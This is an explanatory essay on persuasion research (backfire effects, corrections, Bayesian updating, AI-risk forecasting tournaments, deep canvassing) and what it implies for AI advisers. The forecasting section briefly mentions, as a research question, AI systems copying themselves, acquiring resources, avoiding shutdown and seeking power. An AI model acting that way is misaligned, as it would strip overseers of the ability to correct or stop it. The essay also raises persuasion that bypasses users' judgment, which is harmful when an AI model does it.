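# The limits of argument in changing entrenched beliefs, and what they mean for AI advisers

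## The claim under test and how a change of mind is measured

Persuasion researchers study how people change their beliefs and attitudes when others try to influence them. Most of this research comes from social psychology, with a good deal from political science and public health. A long-standing practical problem is how to change the mind of someone who is sure of something false, such as a parent who is certain that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, a claim that scientists have discredited. A doctor could go through the evidence and explain why the claim is wrong. A neighbour who once had the same fear could describe getting a child vaccinated anyway. Or someone could ask the parent what the belief rests on and what would cast doubt on it, and then mostly listen.

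A common view holds that the doctor will do worst. It bundles together three claims that can be tested separately:

1. Direct argument, which means openly giving someone reasons and evidence against what they believe, leaves firm beliefs where they were or even backfires and strengthens them.
2. Stories from people like the listener change firm beliefs more than direct argument does.
3. Reasons and scenarios that people produce for themselves change firm beliefs more than direct argument does.

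The first claim compares argument with doing nothing, and recent experiments with AI systems have cast doubt on it. The other two compare one method with another, so they need experiments that test the methods against each other. Researchers who find that a neighbour's story works better than silence still don't know whether it works better than hearing from the doctor.

The designers of AI assistants face the same choice of methods. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If one method changes minds more than the others, or does so by bypassing people's judgment, a single company's decision to use it affects a very large number of conversations.

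### What makes a belief entrenched

A belief is entrenched when a person holds it with high confidence and connects it to their values, identity or wider outlook, so that it tends to survive contrary evidence. Confidence alone doesn't make a belief entrenched. Someone can be sure that a shop closes at six and drop the belief on reading a different time on the door, because nothing else in their life depends on it.

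The nearest established concept in psychology is attitude strength. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) describes strong attitudes as ones that last, resist change, and affect what people think and do. Certainty, importance, a moral basis and a link to identity all tend to go with strength, but Petty and colleagues advise treating them as distinct properties, since nobody has managed to reduce them to one scale. Two research teams can therefore each recruit "firm believers" and get different kinds of people. Certainty can also be easy to raise. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took either a very easy or a very hard quiz. The experimenters told them that the score showed how much they had thought about the message. Students who took the easy quiz were more certain of their opinion and more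 willing to act on it than those who took the hard one, although the quiz had not changed the opinion itself.

If "entrenched" partly means resistant to evidence, then the first claim is close to true by definition. A fair test has to identify firm believers by something researchers can measure before the argument starts, such as how confident people are in the belief or how important it is to them, and then see whether the argument changes their minds.

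*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. It covered 38 studies in which people who cared more or less about an issue received a message arguing for a position, and it grouped the studies by why people cared. Some issues, such as abortion or the Vietnam War, touched people's lasting values. Others affected outcomes that people wanted fairly soon. In a typical study of the second kind, students heard a case for compulsory final exams, either at their own university or at a distant one. In a smaller group of studies, people cared because they expected others to see and judge their answers.

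The table gives the difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations (d, explained later). A minus sign means the message persuaded the highly involved people less.

| Why the issue mattered | All studies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcomes | 0.02 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

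The top row supports part of the common view. Where values were at stake, people who cared a lot moved less, even when the arguments were good. Better arguments did roughly halve the difference. The −0.48 compares two groups that both heard the argument, so it would be negative even if the argument had persuaded both, for example if the less involved people had moved twelve points towards the message and the highly involved people four. The result therefore shows that values make persuasion harder, but it doesn't show that argument fails.

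The middle row is weaker evidence for the power of argument than it looks. People with something to gain or lose responded more to strong arguments and less to weak ones, but Johnson and Eagly found this pattern mainly in the work of one group of researchers with ties to Ohio State University. The averages from other teams did not differ reliably from zero. A doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, reports two experiments in which the pattern appeared only among people who knew little about the topic. It may therefore not apply to the parent with the vaccine fear, who has probably read a lot about the subject.

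Most of the value studies sorted people by how much they already cared, so the committed people may also have known more or felt surer, and those differences could account for some of the gap. Johnson and Eagly doubted that they explained the whole gap, because the studies had measured commitment in so many different ways. Removing three outlying studies shrank the average to −0.32. Nearly all the participants were undergraduates, and the messages averaged about 560 words, much shorter than a real argument with a doctor.

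Some methods may even work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Petty and colleagues point out that attitudes based on emotion tend to be stronger than attitudes based on reasoning, yet emotional messages have changed them more than the same messages changed attitudes based on reasoning. Most later studies found the same. For a long time, researchers avoided topics like abortion because they expected people not to change their minds, which left a gap in the evidence on the topics where the common view makes its strongest claim.

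An argument may fail for reasons that have little to do with the listener's motives. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review article, distinguishes unwillingness to be influenced from a failed attempt to persuade, because the attempt may just have been badly made. Only unwillingness involves motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

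### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing at least four things. A parent might believe that a vaccine causes autism (a factual belief), think that vaccines are bad (an attitude), plan not to vaccinate their next child (an intention) and, eventually, not vaccinate that child (a behaviour). A method can change one of these without affecting the others, or shift them in opposite directions.

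This happened in an experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, reported in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014). In 2011 they randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read or see one of four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine, or a text about bird feeding. One message used wording from a government health agency to set out the evidence against a link with autism, and it reduced belief in the link. But among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also cut the estimated share who said they were very likely to vaccinate a future child from 70% to 45%. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents gave up the autism claim and called other worries to mind to defend their general dislike of vaccines. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Strictly speaking, the message did not backfire on the false claim, since belief in that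 claim fell.

Another message was a story in which a mother describes her baby son's time in hospital with measles. It made parents more likely to expect serious side effects from the vaccine. Among the least favourable third, the estimated share who thought such effects very likely rose from 7.7% to 13.8%. This shows that a vivid story about a disease can increase fear of the vaccine. But it is at best an indirect test of the second claim, because the mother was a stranger describing a frightening illness, not a neighbour describing a change of mind.

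Single experiments of this kind are noisy. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) reports nearly the reverse result on beliefs. The experiment randomly assigned 585 parents to read either a correction of the same autism claim or a text about bird feeding. The correction reduced the belief that vaccines cause serious side effects but made no difference to the belief about autism.

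*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), a much larger study, tested published fact-checks on 10,600 people. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about five points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who were most sceptical of vaccines beforehand improved least. The study detected no change in attitudes to vaccines or in the intention to get one. It was large enough to detect quite a small change in attitudes, but its measure of intention was much less sensitive and could have missed a modest change.

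The effect of persuasion shrinks further between intention and behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions account for only 18 to 23% of the variation in people's later behaviour. In experiments that produced medium-to-large changes in intention, behaviour changed by a small-to-medium amount. Neither Nyhan and colleagues nor Porter and colleagues checked whether anyone got vaccinated, and persuasion experiments tend to measure only questionnaire answers.

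### How researchers put a size on a change

Suppose researchers ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that a vaccine is dangerous. The average rating is 75. Half of the people, chosen at random, then talk to a doctor, and the other half talk about something unrelated. Afterwards, the group that talked to a doctor averages 62 and the other group averages 72.

Average agreement fell 13 points, from 75 to 62, in the group that talked to the doctor, but it also fell 3 points in the control group, which heard no argument. People give slightly different answers when they see a question twice, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to drift back towards the middle. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the conversation, so the doctor's effect is the gap between them at the end, 72 − 62 = 10. This difference between treated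 and control groups on a 0 to 100 agreement scale is called a percentage-point shift.

Many studies use other scales, and to compare them researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is the standardized effect, d. If the standard deviation here is 25 points:

d = (72 − 62) / 25 = 0.40

A d of 0.40 is a real effect, but it leaves a great deal of overlap between the two groups. If answers follow a bell curve, about 66% of the control group rate the vaccine as more dangerous than the average person in the treated group does.

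Dividing by the standard deviation can mislead when studies recruit different people. Suppose another team admits only firm believers. Their answers will bunch near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of perhaps 15, and the same 10-point shift becomes a d of 0.67, even though the conversation was no more effective. So it helps to know the shift in points and who took part, as well as d. An average also hides who moved. An average drop of 10 points could mean that everyone's belief weakened a little, or that one person in five dropped by 50 points and the others did not move.

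Researchers can also measure how long a change lasts. If they come back a month later and find the treated group at 68 and the control group still at 72, the effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so 40% of it is left. When Porter and colleagues went back to participants in seven of their ten countries after two weeks, 39% of the effect remained, though this remainder was small enough that chance could perhaps explain it (p = 0.06). The studies that Johnson and Eagly pooled all measured persuasion soon after the message, so they provide no evidence about decay. For most purposes, an 8-point change that shrinks to 7 is more useful than a 12-point change that shrinks to 3.

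### How far evidence should move someone

None of these measures shows whether a person *ought* to have changed their mind, or by how much. The usual standard for that is Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly someone believes a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should believe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

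Say the parent is 90% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, which is odds of 9 to 1. A health agency then announces that a large study found no harm. If the parent thinks there is a 10% chance of such an announcement when a vaccine is dangerous and a 90% chance when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The new odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the parent should now be 50% sure. A parent who started out 99% sure should still be about 92% sure after the same announcement. That parent looks stubborn but has followed the rule correctly, though perhaps from a strange starting belief.

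Trust affects the size of the shift through the likelihood ratio. A parent who suspects that the agency would probably announce good news anyway might put the two chances at 80% and 90%. The ratio is then 8/9, and 90% confidence should fall only to about 89%. Such a small shift does not prove motivated reasoning, though an observer could easily take it for that. The reasoning may be motivated if the parent distrusts the agency only because the news is unwelcome. Researchers seldom know what likelihoods their participants have in mind, so they can rarely work out the correct shift for a given person.

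A change of mind toward the truth also breaks the rule if it is larger than the evidence justifies. Suppose the parent is 90% confident that the vaccine seriously harms one child in a hundred, then learns that the neighbour's child had it and is fine. Even if the parent were right, 99 in 100 vaccinated children would be fine, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.99 and the parent's confidence should barely fall. If the neighbour's story lowers it to 60%, the parent is closer to the truth but has given one healthy child far too much weight.

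## What happens when a belief meets a counterargument

Suppose the doctor tells the parent about a large study that found no more autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones. For this to change the parent's mind, the parent has to trust the doctor, accept that the researchers did the study properly, fail to think of a good reply, and let the result count against a general dislike of vaccines. The argument can fail at any of these points. The parent leaves with the same opinion in each case, so the doctor may not be able to tell which point it was, but the remedies differ. If the parent distrusts the doctor, hearing about a second study from the same doctor won't help.

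### Where an argument loses its force

The easiest way to resist a counterargument is to doubt its source. Someone who thinks that doctors repeat whatever a health agency tells them doesn't have to look at the study a doctor cites. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments from before the 2016 US presidential election, in which people rated statements by Donald Trump and then read explanations of which ones were false. Whether the explanation came from Republicans or Democrats mattered less than the experimenters had expected, and whether people supported Trump mattered more. Trust in the person who made a claim may therefore protect it better than distrust of the person correcting it.

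People who do look at the evidence may judge it more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. In it, 48 undergraduates, some in favour of capital punishment and some against, each saw two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One seemed to show that it does and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so the same research design supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and thought its methods were better. After seeing both studies, they also reported holding their original view more strongly. This movement further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence is called attitude polarization.

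Because the experimenters swapped the methods, the quality of the studies can't explain the ratings. It is harder to tell whether motivated reasoning explains them. A student who wants the death penalty to deter murder and a student who merely expects it to will both be suspicious of a study that finds no deterrence, much as a physicist would doubt a perpetual motion machine. Only the first student is judging the evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

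Students' prior beliefs can justify their suspicion of an unexpected result, but not their polarization. Suppose two studies looked equally good before anyone saw the results, and their results point in opposite directions, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. These multiply to 1, so a student who reads both should finish with the same belief they started with, whatever it was. A student who ends up surer has counted the original belief twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to give the unwelcome study less weight.

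Later work has supported harsher scrutiny of opposing evidence more strongly than it has supported polarization. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people judged essays on controversial issues by whether they agreed with them. They found polarization on capital punishment in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed, the same measure Lord and colleagues had used. Such reports are weak evidence, because someone who has just criticized the opposing study may feel surer without having changed their attitude. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separated people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who went from a neutral view to a moderate one. Only the first change is polarization, and it occurred, but infrequently. The changes seemed to come from simply thinking about the issue.

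Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three much larger survey experiments and found no evidence that giving people information against their views made them hold those views more strongly.

People can also respond to a counterargument by trying to rebut it. Two political scientists studied this in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants accepted arguments for their own side with little question and thought up rebuttals to opposing ones. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they preferred sources likely to agree with them. Their attitudes became more extreme, partly because of these choices. This result may not apply to counterarguments that people can't easily avoid, such as those a patient hears from a doctor.

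Finally, people may accept the fact and keep the attitude. In *Processing political misinformation*, Trump's supporters believed his false statements less after seeing corrections, but they did not change how they planned to vote. This need not be irrational, because an attitude can rest on several reasons and an argument may refute only one of them. A voter may support a candidate because of taxes, judges, party loyalty and a dislike of the opponent, and learning that the candidate got a statistic wrong doesn't change any of those reasons.

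### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A correction might leave people more convinced of a false claim if they argue back hard enough. The best-known report of this backfire effect comes from an experiment that Nyhan and Reifler ran in 2005 and published in 2010. Participants read a mock news article containing a real quotation from President George W. Bush, which implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 US invasion. Some versions added a correction from an official report, which had found no stockpiles and no weapons programme. Among right-leaning participants, those who read the correction agreed *more* that Iraq had had the weapons than those who didn't. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the experiment as a famous illustration and adds that the effect had been found many times since.

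The backfire finding was doubtful from the start. *Processing political misinformation* points out that when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives cared less about the war by then. That would fit the idea that corrections backfire only when people feel strongly about the issue, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and chance would explain the difference just as well.

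The largest search for the effect was a set of five experiments, published in 2019, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. The experimenters chose polarized issues and used claims by politicians from both parties. For instance, they answered a Republican congressman's claim that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion with the fact that the number of abortions had fallen during Obama's first term. None of the corrections caused backfire. Haglin's 2017 replication of one of Nyhan and Reifler's vaccine experiments had not found it either.

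Researchers have also tested a second kind of backfire, which depends on memory rather than motives. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim. A week later, people may have forgotten the correction but still find the claim familiar, and mistake that familiarity for truth. An earlier team had found that setting vaccine myths beside the facts increased belief in the myths. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated that experiment with better measures and added a condition that only listed the myths and labelled them false, which should have been the most likely to backfire. No version increased belief in the myths, either immediately or after a week. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* tested corrections of claims that people had never heard before. The first of its three experiments found a backfire effect after a week, but the combined evidence from all three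 was against it.

*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarizes two explanations that Swire-Thompson and colleagues have proposed for why several careful teams saw backfire. Participants may guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. Or the questions may be unreliable, since most studies that found backfire measured belief with a single question.

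An unreliable question can make a correction seem to backfire when it has worked. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but each person's answers to a single question also vary at random from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two answers then has a random error of about 21 points (15 × √2), so about 41% of people will give a higher answer after the correction than before it, even though everyone's belief fell. If the researchers average nine questions with independent errors, the random error in each person's score shrinks to 5 points, and the share of people whose score rises falls to about 24%.

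Comparing large groups cancels most of this noise. More of it remains when a team compares a few dozen strong conservatives who read the correction with a few dozen who didn't, and a team that checks enough subgroups will eventually find one whose beliefs seem to have moved away from the correction.

Researchers have used large samples to look for backfire where it should be easiest to find, and they have mostly seen people move a little towards the facts. This doesn't prove that backfire never happens, but very little evidence remains that argument strengthens firm beliefs.

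### How much a correction changes, and for how long

Argument can have a limited effect even when it doesn't backfire. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 sets of results from 6,878 people, measured how much corrections reduce belief in false reports and how much of that belief remains. In a typical experiment, some people read a false report, others read the report and then a correction, and others read neither, so researchers can compare each pair of groups.

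| Comparison | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| False report against no report | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| False report and correction against false report alone | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| False report and correction against no report | 0.75 to 1.06 |

The middle row shows that corrections worked very well by the standards of persuasion research. The bottom row shows that people who read the false report and its correction still believed the claim considerably more than people who had never come across it.

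False claims persisted more, and corrections worked less well, when people had come up with reasons for the false claim. Someone who hears that a vaccine causes autism and then works out how an injection could harm a developing brain still has that explanation after the claim has been corrected. People with entrenched beliefs have often had years to collect such reasons, but coming up with reasons against those beliefs might weaken them in the same way. More detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also, unexpectedly, with more persistence of the false claim. The link with persistence is a correlation, and it may exist because researchers wrote longer rebuttals for claims that were harder to dislodge.

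These large effects probably don't apply to the parent, because many of the experiments correct a made-up report that people read minutes earlier and have no stake in. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may be 60% less effective against real misinformation than against invented claims. It also cites a later meta-analysis of corrections to science misinformation, on subjects such as COVID-19 and climate change, that found no statistically significant average effect.

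*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. It also concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, and that polite corrections work no better than rude ones.

The two assessments are closer than they sound. Fact-checks on COVID-19 vaccines reliably moved people by a few points in ten countries, which looks like a failure next to a d of 1.2. An average effect that isn't statistically significant means only that the researchers couldn't rule out zero. The evidence supports a modest effect on real beliefs, which may be even smaller where political identity is involved. But nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts, and much longer factual exchanges with AI systems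 have since produced larger effects.

A modest effect also fades, as the benefit of the COVID-19 fact-checks did within two weeks. Forgetting is one explanation, since the correction was a single short text and the old belief had many supports. The parent also goes home to the same friends and websites, which may supply the false claim again. The correction has not backfired if the belief ends up no stronger than it began. Repeating the correction may be enough to counter fading, but repeating one that backfired would strengthen the false belief further.

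### How Bayes' rule can allow a move away from an argument

Backfire may yet turn out to be real in one situation, when people first meet a false claim through its correction and have reason to be sceptical of that correction. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, such people relied more on the false claim when they answered open-ended questions. The effect didn't show up on rating scales, so the evidence is mixed, but probability theory makes it less strange than it looks.

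Suppose three listeners each think there is a 30% chance that a vaccine is safe, and an expert tells them it is. They differ only in how likely they think the expert would be to say this if the vaccine were safe and if it were unsafe.

| What the listener thinks of the expert | Chance of "it's safe" if it is safe | Chance of "it's safe" if it isn't | New belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
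| Usually gets it right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 66% |
| Would say it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Reassures people more during a cover-up | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22% |

All three start from odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The first listener's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds to 1.93, a probability of 66%. The second listener's ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 30%. The third thinks officials are more likely to defend a vaccine when they have something to hide than when nobody has reason to worry about it. This listener's ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, which lowers the odds to 0.29, a probability of 22%.

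The third listener followed Bayes' rule exactly and still moved away from the expert's claim. The first and third listeners began with the same belief and heard the same sentence, but they are now 44 points apart. So motivated reasoning can't be inferred just because two groups move apart after hearing the same expert, or because someone is less convinced after a reassurance.

It doesn't show good judgment either, since the third listener's theory about experts may be badly wrong. One way to check the reasoning is to ask what the listener would have concluded if the expert had *not* called the vaccine safe. The listener puts the chance of that silence at 0.4 if the vaccine is safe and 0.1 if it isn't, so silence should raise their belief that it is safe from 30% to about 63%. A real person with a cover-up theory might well treat silence as evidence of danger too. But the reassurance and its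 absence can't both be evidence of danger under any set of likelihoods, so someone who reasons that way has broken the rule.

The example also shows why adding more experts can be a mistake. If the third listener hears from a second, independent expert and views that expert the same way, belief in the vaccine's safety drops again, to 16%. A source such as a long-standing critic of the manufacturer would help more, because the listener would not expect the critic to be reassuring during a cover-up.

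### Long arguments among informed people

People might change their views more than they do after a short correction from a stranger if they had months to talk, knew the subject and had good reasons to listen. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, has tested this twice. Both times, participants disagreed most sharply about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

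The first test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They forecast the chance of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. FRI offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

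The median AI expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say it would be puzzling that four months of discussion changed participants' views so little if they were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how much other people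 worried about AI.

Some participants blamed the format instead. In comments on the announcement, one wrote that comment threads were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime.

FRI's second test addressed that objection. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would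 change their minds the most.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. The project had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

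In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarize a view without understanding it well. But the result is evidence against the common hope that people would agree if they heard each other out.

Most of the disagreement was not about what would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the best question for bringing the two sides together was whether evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants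 tended to be about whether researchers could keep AI systems pursuing human goals, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

The remaining disagreement was partly about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But their median estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

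This rested on more general views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, and was more willing to follow a long argument to its conclusion. So even a well-put theoretical argument was weak evidence to the sceptics, who said they would respond to demonstrations.

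The starting numbers also made agreement harder. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 300. It would also be inconsistent for someone at 0.1% to expect much movement. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their forecast above 1%, their forecast should already be higher than 0.1%.

People who know a debate well may also keep their views simply because they have heard the arguments before. The same evidence should change a belief only once, and a familiar argument has already had its effect. A small survey fits this explanation. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk that made the case for extinction risk from AI, followed by a conversation that also raised counterarguments. Among the 89 who answered both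 before and after, those who had heard a little about the subject before the event raised their estimate of the risk by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised it by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was the speaker. It is still a useful reason for caution about the FRI results, because the two FRI groups were selected for their firm disagreement on a question they had already studied, which makes them among the hardest audiences to persuade.

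By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, with the superforecasters further off. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to how much existential risk they saw, so neither side could point to its record to settle the argument.

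Opinions did move without an organized debate. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale on which 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The most likely cause is that forecasters had watched AI systems improve for nine months, although the survey results can't prove it.

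In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the superforecasters were more worried than the experts on one question. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, against the experts' 62%. This doesn't show that the old dispute is over, because such an event is far milder than extinction and the panel is not the same group that argued in 2022 and 2023.

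## Personal stories and conversations without judgment

The doctor's argument would probably move the parent a little, and the effect would then fade. The common view is that the neighbour who once had the same fear would do better. If so, there are several possible reasons, because the neighbour tells a story instead of citing studies, is a peer and not an expert, and may spend more of the visit listening. These differences don't always occur together. A doctor can describe vaccinating their own child, a neighbour can recite statistics, and either of them can listen or lecture. We need to know which differences would make the neighbour more persuasive, because not everyone can copy all of them. An AI adviser can listen and cite statistics, but it has no children to tell a story about.

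### Why a story might meet less resistance

Narrative persuasion is a change of belief or attitude caused by a story instead of by stated reasons. The usual explanation starts from people's tendency to look for objections when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, give the example of telling someone that immigrants are only a small share of the US population. The listener can immediately answer that immigrants will still compete for jobs. A story about one immigrant's life makes no such explicit claim, so it is harder to argue with, and people are less likely to see it as manipulation.

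Psychologists think two kinds of involvement with a story keep listeners from forming objections. One is transportation, or absorption in the plot, which makes listeners less aware that anyone is trying to persuade them. The other is identification with a character, which builds trust, so listeners will accept things they might reject from a stranger. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pools experiments that compared stories with other messages, and its results support transportation as part of the reason stories persuade in the short term.

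Listening without judgment is supposed to help in a different way, because people have less to defend when the listener asks for their view and shows no disapproval of it. Someone who gives up an opinion has to admit a mistake, and may also feel disloyal to their party or worry about being easily led. Kalla and Broockman add that people in such a conversation may start to give arguments for the other side themselves.

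### What deep canvassers do

Political organizers combine these ideas in deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal experiences. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, recounts that two graduate students, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, could not replicate a famous study of the method, which turned out to be fraudulent. That study had reported that a 20-minute talk with a gay canvasser changed attitudes for at least nine months. Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment in Miami, published in 2016, and found that conversations with 501 people reduced prejudice against transgender people (d = 0.16).

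Their next project included conversations about unauthorized immigrants, which followed a script:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side.
2. The two talk about immigrants they have known. Canvassers who are immigrants talk about themselves.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it.
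4. The canvasser asks questions that invite the voter to work out what these stories imply for the policy.
5. Only then does the canvasser address common misconceptions and give reasons for supporting immigrants. The canvasser ends by asking whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

Canvassers were supposed to show curiosity and not criticize anything the voter said, however hostile it was to immigrants. According to the organizers' own account, *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019), the compassion question came from trial and error, with teams testing and revising the script two to four times a week. They had also tried asking about a time when the voter showed compassion to someone else, but canvassers felt that this produced less understanding of what immigrants go through.

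### Three field experiments

Kalla and Broockman tested conversations like this in three experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In each experiment, they recruited voters for a series of opinion surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing, then randomly assigned them to different conversations. A comparison group had a short chat about something else, such as plastic bags. The surveys then measured prejudice against the group discussed in the main conversations and support for policies that would help that group.

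| Topic and setting | What the conversation contained | Average length | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, at the door | Exchanged stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, at the door | Arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, at the door | Exchanged stories, a story on video and arguments | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, at the door | A story on video and arguments | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
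| Transgender people, by phone | Exchanged stories and arguments | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

The immigration experiment matters most here because it compared the two methods directly. It ran in central Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. The version with stories increased support for inclusive policies by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after an average of four and a half months. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant (d = 0.06, p < 0.01).

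This is the best evidence for the common view, but it is narrower than it first appears. In the arguments-only version, canvassers made a few standard points in about five minutes, which is far less than going through the evidence in detail with someone who raises objections. The version with stories included the same arguments and lasted twice as long. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the extra time with something else would have created a new confound, and that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. Their reply is reasonable, but six more minutes of good, specific argument might still have worked as well as the stories.

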